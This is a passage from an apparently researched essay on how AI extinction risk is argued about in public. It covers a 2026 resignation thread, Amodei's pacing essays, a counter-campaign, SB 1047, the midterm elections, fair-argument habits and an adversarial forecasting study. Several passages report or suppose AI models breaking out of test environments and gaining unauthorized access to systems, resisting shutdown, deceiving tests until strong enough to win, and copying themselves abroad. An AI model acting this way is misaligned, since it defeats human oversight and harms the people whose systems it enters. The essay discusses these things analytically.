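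Coxon may not explain these numbers, because Trippenbach and colleagues had already found in 2025 that about 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, and that this figure had held steady. The questions differ too much for the percentages to be compared directly. The biggest change in September seems to have been in how important people thought the subject was, since many had worried about it for years without ranking it among their main concerns.

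### An insider's word

The message tests were about whether people take action, such as calling a representative. Coxon drew wide attention by writing about extinction, but this need not contradict the tests, because someone who reads a thread with horror and shares it may still never take such action.

The speaker also matters. Trippenbach and colleagues varied what a message was about, but much of the force of Coxon's thread came from who wrote it. He had just given up his job, and he claimed to know what colleagues said in private, which outsiders could not check. People still at the company then backed him up. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, as replying that "Jacob is correct here" and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Readers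 who suspected Coxon of exaggerating his colleagues' fears now had confirmation from a named colleague.

An insider's warning is not enough by itself to draw a large audience, since the earlier resignation posts by Leike and Sharma reached far fewer people than Coxon did in September. One difference was that over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Coxon cited one of these incidents, an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, as a warning shot. Readers who might have dismissed the same words in 2024 had recently seen news that seemed to support them.

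Luck probably played a part too. Many people have warned of extinction on X, and the post that spread furthest gets the most discussion. To separate these explanations, researchers could show people the same paragraph about extinction attributed to different sources, such as a departing employee, a professor and a campaign group, and do the same with a paragraph about jobs. If attribution to the employee made both paragraphs more persuasive by the same amount, insider testimony would be persuasive in general. If it helped only the extinction paragraph, that would suggest people doubt that danger mainly because they don't know whom to believe about it.

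### Amodei's essays

Amodei published several long essays in 2026, and his tone changed less than his proposals did. In January he criticized "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024 in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But he also wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared governments to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

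The essay that mattered most appeared on the weekend after Coxon's thread. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models and proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
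- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He made his case by warning that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, rather than by telling a story of extinction. This warning is closer to the concrete danger that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, although few voters personally remember a botnet. He also explained why he now favored slowing down, although he had seen little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

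The thread may have affected when Amodei published his essay more than what he proposed in it. He attributed his change of mind to AI's growing ability to build its successors and to the Hugging Face incident, though he would have had good reason not to credit an employee who had just called his company irresponsible. But an essay with a three-step plan and a new commitment on evaluators would be difficult to prepare in four or five days, and more than a thousand AI company employees had already asked in July for the means to slow down.

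An essay can persuade a reader that AI is dangerous and also turn that reader against its author. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. He concluded that people should take Amodei's writing seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

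In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Axios reported in December that Sacks had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", a charge he had already made more than a year before the plan appeared, but he also objected to its costs for small models.

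### The counter-campaign

Coxon's thread spread quickly, and critics responded almost as quickly. Two days after it appeared, the conservative site Townhall published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), announcing in the headline that the story had become "a Lot More Complicated". Critics on X called people worried about AI woke and a cult, and linked them to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk.

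Johnston tried to find out who was behind the attacks. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts that promoted them. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", that the evaluation group METR deserves suspicion, and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated before Coxon resigned, and each spiked afterward.

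He concluded that the backlash came largely from accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and political groups working for the industry. He named Leading the Future, Andreessen's investment firm and *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left who regard fears about AI as industry hype.

Johnston is a party to this dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises, and OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025. He concedes that well-funded organizations also promote warnings about AI and that these organizations deserve skepticism. Anyone can look up the funding ties he describes.

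His method doesn't support all of his conclusions. He searched for particular attacks and then studied the accounts that made them most often, which are likely to belong to professionals because professionals post all day. To learn what share of the backlash came from the industry, he would have needed a random sample of all critical posts. The spikes are also weak evidence of coordination, since strangers who dislike effective altruism would all post about it in the week when it was in the news. Erickson's column about the accounts that spread Coxon's thread, written from the other side, has much the same weakness, because people who already agree can look coordinated even when they aren't.

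Johnston thinks the effort "is working", and his evidence comes mainly from politicians. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Public concern was still high in polls published two to four weeks after the backlash began. It might have been higher without the backlash, but nobody tested this.

### From essays into official speech

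Quotation is clearer evidence of influence than timing because it shows where the words came from. In September 2023, four months after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read it to the European Parliament and credited it to experts. British prime minister Rishi Sunak quoted it in a speech that October, adding that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk.

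The effect of the words is less clear. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, treat von der Leyen's speech as a sign that the story of catastrophe is "materializing in policy decisions". But the Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years before the statement, so the speech did not prompt the law. It may have helped to keep the most powerful models on the agenda while negotiators finished the Act.

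Some of their other examples are weaker. They say that ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the center of American policy, but Andreessen is the best-known opponent of that idea. They also mention Musk's alliance with President Trump, which doesn't show that Trump shares Musk's worry about AI. One of Trump's first acts on returning to office in January 2025 was to revoke Biden's order on AI safety.

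Trump's language changed several times in the autumn of 2026. The Daily News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026) reported that on 14 September he wrote that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX". He was answering Amodei, Altman and Musk, according to The Vindicator's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' blasts data center opposition* (2026), and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail. This is fairly direct evidence that calls to slow AI reached the president, though they had the opposite of their intended effect on him. He need not have taken the word "hoax" from a skeptical essay, because he has used it for years about climate change and investigations into himself. But the "SICK conspiracy" he alleged in the same post resembles the claim, already popular on X by then, that the warnings were a paid campaign.

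Two weeks later Trump hosted the heads of the companies at the White House. On 29 September six of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord on self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Amodei's essay may have shaped the accord, which resembles the first step of his plan, but the administration was already moving toward voluntary checks before Coxon resigned. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* shows that Trump had set up voluntary government testing of advanced models months before the accord, over Sacks's opposition.

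On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Alarmed writers had for years used the term for a machine they feared. Taken literally, the order would apply it to all AI, including a government spam filter. The change could make a proposal to ban superintelligence sound like a proposal to ban all AI, whether or not anyone intended that.

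In early November, Reuters reported the president as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". At least in those remarks, he no longer treated the danger as imaginary. Public alarm may have contributed to this change, but so may the series of security incidents that summer, the approaching election or the executives who had visited him.

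Companies have also borrowed language from the essays. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The phrase's use there shows how ordinary it has become, but it is poor evidence of how likely the company thinks extinction is, because companies list every danger they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

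### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Supporters and opponents both described it in terms that its text did not always support. The Center for AI Safety's political arm helped sponsor it. Bareis and colleagues call the bill's framing "distinctly alarmist" and quote a description of its aim as preventing catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

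That sounds like science fiction, but it also follows from the bill's criteria for covering models. The rules would initially have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a number no publicly known model had reached at the time. xAI's Grok 3 probably passed it in February 2025, less than five months after the governor's veto. The final text doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence. It defines a "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from an AI acting with little human oversight; or comparably grave harm.

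| Claim about the bill | What the text provided |
|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. | An early version required some statements under penalty of perjury, which punishes deliberate lies. Legislators removed this in August 2024, before the final vote. |
| It would crush startups. | Startups below the cost thresholds had no direct duties. Adapting someone else's large model counted only if it cost more than $10 million. |
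| A "kill switch" would end open models, which anyone can download. | Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. They did have to take reasonable care about what others might do with modified versions. |
| It was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. | It required a safety plan, outside audits and reports of incidents. It did not require a license or government approval before release. |

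The first claim, made by venture capitalists, was wrong about what perjury is. The third was partly right. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li worried that companies would stop sharing models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them, and the duty of reasonable care gave her some basis for this. The last claim, made by Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, is a judgment rather than an error, but anyone who thought a superintelligence might kill everyone had little reason to expect an annual audit to prevent it.

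Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he did not mention jail, and he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that rules based on a model's size could give the public a false sense of security, because a small model in a hospital or a power grid might do more harm than a large one answering trivial questions. The false claims may still have influenced him indirectly, by stirring up opposition among founders and investors that he had to consider. OpenAI and several members of Congress had also told him they opposed the bill, and his public explanation may have left out such pressure. A year later he signed a milder law on catastrophic risks by the same senator, so alarm about such risks had not made legislation impossible in California.

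### The elections of November 2026

Several politicians responded to Coxon directly. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont quoted the people building the technology and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He had already called for AI regulation, so the thread probably gave him a better opportunity to argue for it rather than changing his mind. Days later, Janssen (2026) noted in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* that rival political funds from the technology industry had already spent heavily on the coming elections.

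Trippenbach and colleagues expect that if the public cares more about AI, politicians will make policy to match. Leicht doubts this in *Seductive Salience* and predicts that AI politics "will be about politics, not AI". His prediction gained some support in the weeks after the thread, when a question about how to test software became one about wokeness, globalism and loyalty to the president.

Democrats won both houses of Congress that November. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent issue and says candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Two of the three are the themes that did best in the October 2025 message test, and extinction is not among them. The candidates may have judged well what would appeal to voters, or their consultants may have read similar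 polls.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those favoring safety had done well. Such records are hard to interpret because a group that backs candidates who were going to win anyway will look powerful. To show an effect, an analyst would have to compare similar races with and without the groups' spending.

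Transformer considered strong AI legislation much more likely than before, though Trump would still need to sign it. If Congress does pass such a law, voters' other reasons for preferring Democrats may have contributed more than anything they had read about AI ending the world.

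## How careful writers avoid these moves

A writer can argue that AI will probably kill everyone, or that the idea is nonsense, without distorting the evidence or the other side's views. The habits that make this possible are easy to describe but tedious to keep up. Philosophers, forecasters and psychologists developed most of them for other subjects, and a few groups have now applied them to AI.

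### A habit for each fault

The best protection against straw men is to restate the opposing view so that the people who hold it accept the restatement. In his 2013 book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a procedure for this, which he credited to the psychologist and game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Under Rapoport's rules, a critic takes four steps in order:

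1. Restate the opponent's position so clearly and fairly that the opponent would like to have put it that way.
2. List the points of agreement, especially any that most people would not share.
3. Mention anything learned from the opponent.
4. Only then begin to criticize.

Dennett admitted that he struggled to follow the rules and that some targets don't deserve the trouble. A columnist usually can't send a draft to Yudkowsky or Pinker for approval, but can show it to someone who shares the view being criticized.

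Steelmanning an opposing argument means stating its strongest version before answering it. This differs from restating the argument, because the opponent may reject the strongest version. For example, a skeptic could improve Yudkowsky's case by replacing his near certainty of doom with a 5% risk. That claim is much easier to defend, but Yudkowsky would not accept it as a restatement of his view. A critic needs his actual claim to answer him, but needs the strongest claim, whoever holds it, to find out whether AI is dangerous.

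To avoid appeals to authority, careful writers report the spread of expert answers, the wording of the question and the share of people who replied. They also say what a dissenter is an expert in, because readers use this information. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025), Australians read articles in which someone disputed a scientist's claim. In all three samples, people trusted the scientist more when the person disagreeing lacked relevant expertise.

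A writer can avoid false balance by naming the claim on which experts disagree. For extinction, Koçak and colleagues found, this is usually a forecast or a claim about causes. "Experts disagree about whether weaker systems will give warning of what stronger ones will do" is more useful than "Experts disagree about AI" because readers learn what to look into. Similarly, a writer who says that two dangers compete should say what they compete for, such as grant money or a committee's time.

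When an opponent has a relevant interest, writers should disclose it and then answer the opponent's argument. They should also disclose their own interests, which they forget to mention more often than their opponents'.

A writer can avoid making an unfalsifiable claim by saying in advance what would change their mind, and by how much. The numbers have to be consistent. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and sees a 20% chance that by 2030 researchers will catch an AI secretly copying itself. If that discovery would raise the skeptic's estimate to 3%, its absence has to lower the estimate to 0.5%, because 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%. Someone who would become more worried after bad news but no less worried after its absence has inconsistent estimates.

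Finally, a writer should label a scenario as a scenario, preferably in the same sentence as its most vivid detail. Otherwise people may quote the detail without the label, as they did with *AI 2027*. A writer who also estimates the overall probability of catastrophe should give that estimate separately.

### Two paragraphs rewritten

Here is an invented skeptical paragraph with most of these faults:

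> The doomers are at it again. They think a chatbot will wake up one morning, decide it hates us, and turn us all into paperclips. No serious computer scientist believes this. The people who push it work for companies that want their products to sound godlike. They have been predicting the end for twenty years, and we are still here. Meanwhile, software is turning people down for loans today. Congress should forget about extinction and deal with the harm in front of it.

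The same author could have written:

> People who fear extinction from AI mostly don't expect it to hate us. They argue that a system far more capable than people would resist being switched off, because staying on helps with almost any goal. Researchers are divided over the danger. In a 2023 survey that about 15% of those invited answered, the median estimate for extinction or something about as bad was 5% on most versions of the question. I think the risk is far lower, because for decades AI will depend on power stations and chip factories that people run, which gives us time to notice trouble and fix it. I would think again if an AI kept itself running for a month on computers whose owners were trying to shut it down. Meanwhile, software is turning people down for loans today, and Congress has time for perhaps one AI bill this year. It should forget about extinction and deal with the harm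 in front of it. (I own shares in a company that would have to pay for new safety tests.)

| Original | Fault | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "The doomers are at it again." | It ridicules people without giving a reason. | The author cut it. |
| The chatbot hates us and makes paperclips. | This is a straw man. | The author gives the argument about switching off, which alarmed writers do make. |
| "No serious computer scientist believes this." | This is a false appeal to authority, since Hinton and Bengio are worried. | A survey result replaces it, with the response rate and the outcome that the question described. |
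| The believers work for AI companies. | This is a motive attack, and many of them don't. | The author gives a reason for doubting the danger and discloses a personal interest. |
| "We are still here." | Survivors can only ever observe failed predictions of extinction. | The author names an event that would count against the skeptical view. |
| Loans are a problem today. | This is a false choice, because both problems could be real. | The author says what the two problems compete for, which is time in Congress. |

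The conclusion is the same. Readers can still dispute it, for example by asking whether Congress has time for only one bill, but they are now disputing something the author said.

The alarmed paragraph is also invented:

> Half of all AI researchers say AI will wipe us out, and the godfathers of AI agree. In the spring of 2029, a machine in a San Francisco laboratory will copy itself to servers in forty countries, release a virus and hunt down the survivors with drones. Skeptics say we can just pull the plug, but they are paid not to understand. If today's models seem friendly, that only proves how well they have learned to lie. Governments must stop the training of more powerful AI now.

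A careful version might read:

> I think AI will probably kill everyone if companies keep making it more powerful with today's methods. Most researchers seem to put the danger much lower. In a 2023 survey, which about 15% of those invited answered, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something about as bad was 5% on most versions of the question. Hinton and Bengio are alarmed, while LeCun, who shared a prize with them, is not. I am more worried than most because nobody can reliably check what goals training has given a machine, and one that recognized our tests could pass them until it was strong enough to win. It might, for example, copy itself to servers abroad and later release a virus. The best objection I know is that machines will long need people to run power stations and chip factories. I expect companies to hand that work to machines because it will be cheaper. The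 friendliness of chatbots is weak evidence either way. I would be much less afraid if researchers could read a model's goals from its inner workings and correctly predict what it does when it thinks nobody is watching. I work for a group that campaigns for a halt. Governments must stop the training of more powerful AI now.

The new first sentence is blunter than anything in the original, whose author cited researchers instead of saying "I think". The new version reports what people answered in the survey and includes LeCun among the godfathers of AI. It labels the story as a story and removes the date, the city and the drones, because each detail made it less probable. The author now answers a serious objection instead of the remark about the plug, and discloses their own job instead of guessing at other people's. The original author took friendly behavior as proof that models lie, so both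 friendly and hostile behavior would have confirmed the author's fear. The new version treats friendliness as weak evidence and names a result that would be strong evidence.

Both rewritten paragraphs contain the same sentence about the survey, so each author has to explain why they depart from the median. The rewrites also show that the two authors disagree about how long machines will depend on people, which readers could not have learned from the originals. The drawback is that both paragraphs are at least twice as long.

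### Eight weeks of careful argument

One might expect opponents who follow these habits to move closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly on the recommendation of people who fund or study work on AI risk.

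Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs every two weeks, usually with a moderator, to summarize each other's views. They also looked for cruxes, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising ones.

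The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy.

| Question | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
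| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outdoes people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, but arguments may have contributed little to the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they lowered theirs because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously. One of those three went from 60% to 30%.

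At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They found that each group's summary of the other's arguments mostly matched what the other had written, and concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement. But they didn't ask participants to grade the other side's summaries of their arguments, as Rapoport's first rule requires, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

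A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right. The skeptics' own first argument was that extinction would require many things to go wrong. A summary can therefore be fair on most points and still omit the argument behind the opponent's estimate.

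The cruxes were disappointing. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents, on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The change is small partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%. Otherwise, the average of their future estimates would exceed their present one. The two groups would also respond to different evidence, skeptics most to lethal new technologies and AI systems harmfully seeking power, and concerned participants most to news about alignment research.

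The skeptics and the concerned participants still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would acquire dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought first of the large animals that died out after humans arrived. Another good predictor of whether participants would change their minds was whether their peers did.

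A second commenter on the institute's summary argued that if alarmed writers can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, their argument probably isn't good enough. The commenter has a point, although superforecasters have since been shown to have underestimated the speed of AI progress. The project had no comparison group that argued in the ordinary way, so it can't show whether careful argument works better. It does show that 22 willing people can spend two months on this question, understand each other fairly well and hardly change their minds.

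This may be normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such collaborations in various fields. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. Few projects had a clear winner, but most participants came away with a better understanding of the problem. All of them had finished their projects, though, and people whose collaborations broke down might have been less positive.

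### Writing down the agreement

In July 2025, writers from the *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" teams attended a two-day workshop at a research center in Washington. They looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a list of what they had in common, and both sides rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views.

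Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists 11 points of agreement. Both sides say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want independent audits and better protection for whistleblowers. They also agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, though only *AI 2027* predicts that AI will improve itself explosively.

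The statement is just as useful for its disagreements, which are more specific than most readers of the two original essays would have guessed. For example, both sides expect AI to reach expert scores on most existing tests within a few years, but they disagree about what those scores would show. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI with high scores on programming tests could replace programmers, while the *AI 2027* team thinks some tests are important evidence of how close AI is to doing AI research. Researchers could investigate this by comparing AI's test scores with its performance on real work.

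But agreement between opponents doesn't make a claim true. Both sides also expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with AI still unable to make scientific discoveries on its own. The second expectation already looks doubtful after the mathematical proofs of 2026, and the *AI 2027* forecasters have since moved their dates much earlier.

The second International AI Safety Report does a version of this exercise for governments. It presents experts' views without averaging them or recommending particular policies. On loss of control, it separates what today's systems can do, which is not enough to cause it, from how likely it is later, which experts disagree about. Some consider it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it would be so severe. This is much better than a vague remark that opinions differ. But "some" and "others"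 could mean a handful of dissenters or an even split, and a reader who wants to know which has to go back to the surveys and their problems.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Writers often leave out doubts for fear of looking weak. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first experiment, participants read a short text with a figure on British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only the figure, another saw it with a numerical range, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

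On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Only the drop with the verbal statement was clearly larger than chance. When van der Bles and colleagues combined four experiments, the range slightly reduced trust in the number but had almost no effect on trust in the source. In a test on the BBC News website, some readers saw that unemployment was an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". They noticed the uncertainty and trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

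For essays on AI, this suggests replacing a string of "perhaps" and "possibly" with one range. But van der Bles and colleagues deliberately studied facts about the present, and most of their ranges were narrow. An official statistic that might be off by a few percent is very different from a personal estimate that extinction has a probability "anywhere from 0.1% to 30%". *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) reports that people sometimes receive wide ranges less well than narrow ones.

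*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes evidence that sources are less credible when half the experts assert something and half deny it than when all of them agree that the matter is uncertain. An essay that honestly reports a divided survey may therefore lose readers' trust. If the experts do agree on something, a writer can start with that without misleading anyone. For instance, two opposing groups have jointly said that alignment is unsolved, and an essay could begin there before explaining where they disagree.

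False certainty can also lose a writer trust later. In an experiment reported in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), people read a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine's effectiveness that sounded either certain or uncertain, and then learned that the vaccine worked less well than expected. Trust generally fell, but it fell less among those who had read the uncertain announcement. A writer who names a year for the arrival of superintelligence, or promises that it will never come, takes a similar risk.

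### The case for bluntness

Some alarmed writers think this care is a mistake. People may not read a hedged essay, and those who do may conclude from the author's calm that the danger can't be very serious. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recalls asking MIRI why he should fund it rather than newer groups. It answered "moral clarity". He says MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages, while moderates think caution preserves their access to government and universities. He notes that each side sincerely holds its position and also happens to believe that its own style persuades better. That coincidence is a reason to distrust both beliefs about style.

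Soares gives the fullest defense of bluntness in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published a few months before his book with Yudkowsky appeared in 2025. He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who sounds ashamed of a belief teaches others to look down on it. He also thinks understatement looks suspicious, and doubts that people who expected everyone to die would ask for as little as California's SB 1047 did. He thinks politicians therefore saw the bill as ordinary regulation of a young industry. One of the bill's drafters concluded instead that a milder bill might have passed, and Soares concedes that the bill's failure fits both views.

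His other evidence is the praise his book received before publication. Of about seven national security professionals whom he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He also admits that few of the celebrities they wrote to replied and that most elected officials declined to comment. The praise is some evidence that blunt claims don't repel serious people, but weaker evidence that such claims persuade them, because nobody measured what the endorsers believed beforehand or gave a softer book to a similar group.

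Soares's argument about honesty is stronger. If a writer expects extinction but talks only about audits and chatbots for children, readers will form a false idea of what the writer believes. That is also a misstatement, and a careful tone doesn't excuse it. None of the habits requires it. They restrict what a writer says about the evidence and other people, but the writer can still state a conclusion as strongly as they hold it. Soares makes a similar distinction when he explains that by cowardice he means the content of a message, not its tone.

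Soares's own advice shows how easily a writer can slip from stating a view boldly to appealing selectively to authority. He suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates, heads of AI laboratories and the most cited researchers don't. The question leaves out eminent researchers who disagree, such as LeCun. An appeal to expert opinion would also count against Soares, since most of the researchers who answered the surveys put the risk far below his estimate. He could say "I think this will kill us, and here is why" just as forcefully without the question.

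Collier makes the same kind of complaint about the book, without asking Yudkowsky and Soares to sound less certain. She objects that they use "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot that sent a journalist angry, jealous messages in 2023, as an example of AI's strange behavior without mentioning that such outbursts have since become very rare. She also objects that they compare more hopeful researchers to alchemists, when those researchers expect AI to improve gradually enough for people to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares could have addressed each point in a sentence without changing their title.

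Skeptics can also be blunt if they respond to what others have actually said. Pinker can call a forecast preposterous if he first states it accurately. When Marcus denies that AI will kill all humans by 2030, he is as blunt as Yudkowsky, but he is responding to something Coxon had raised.
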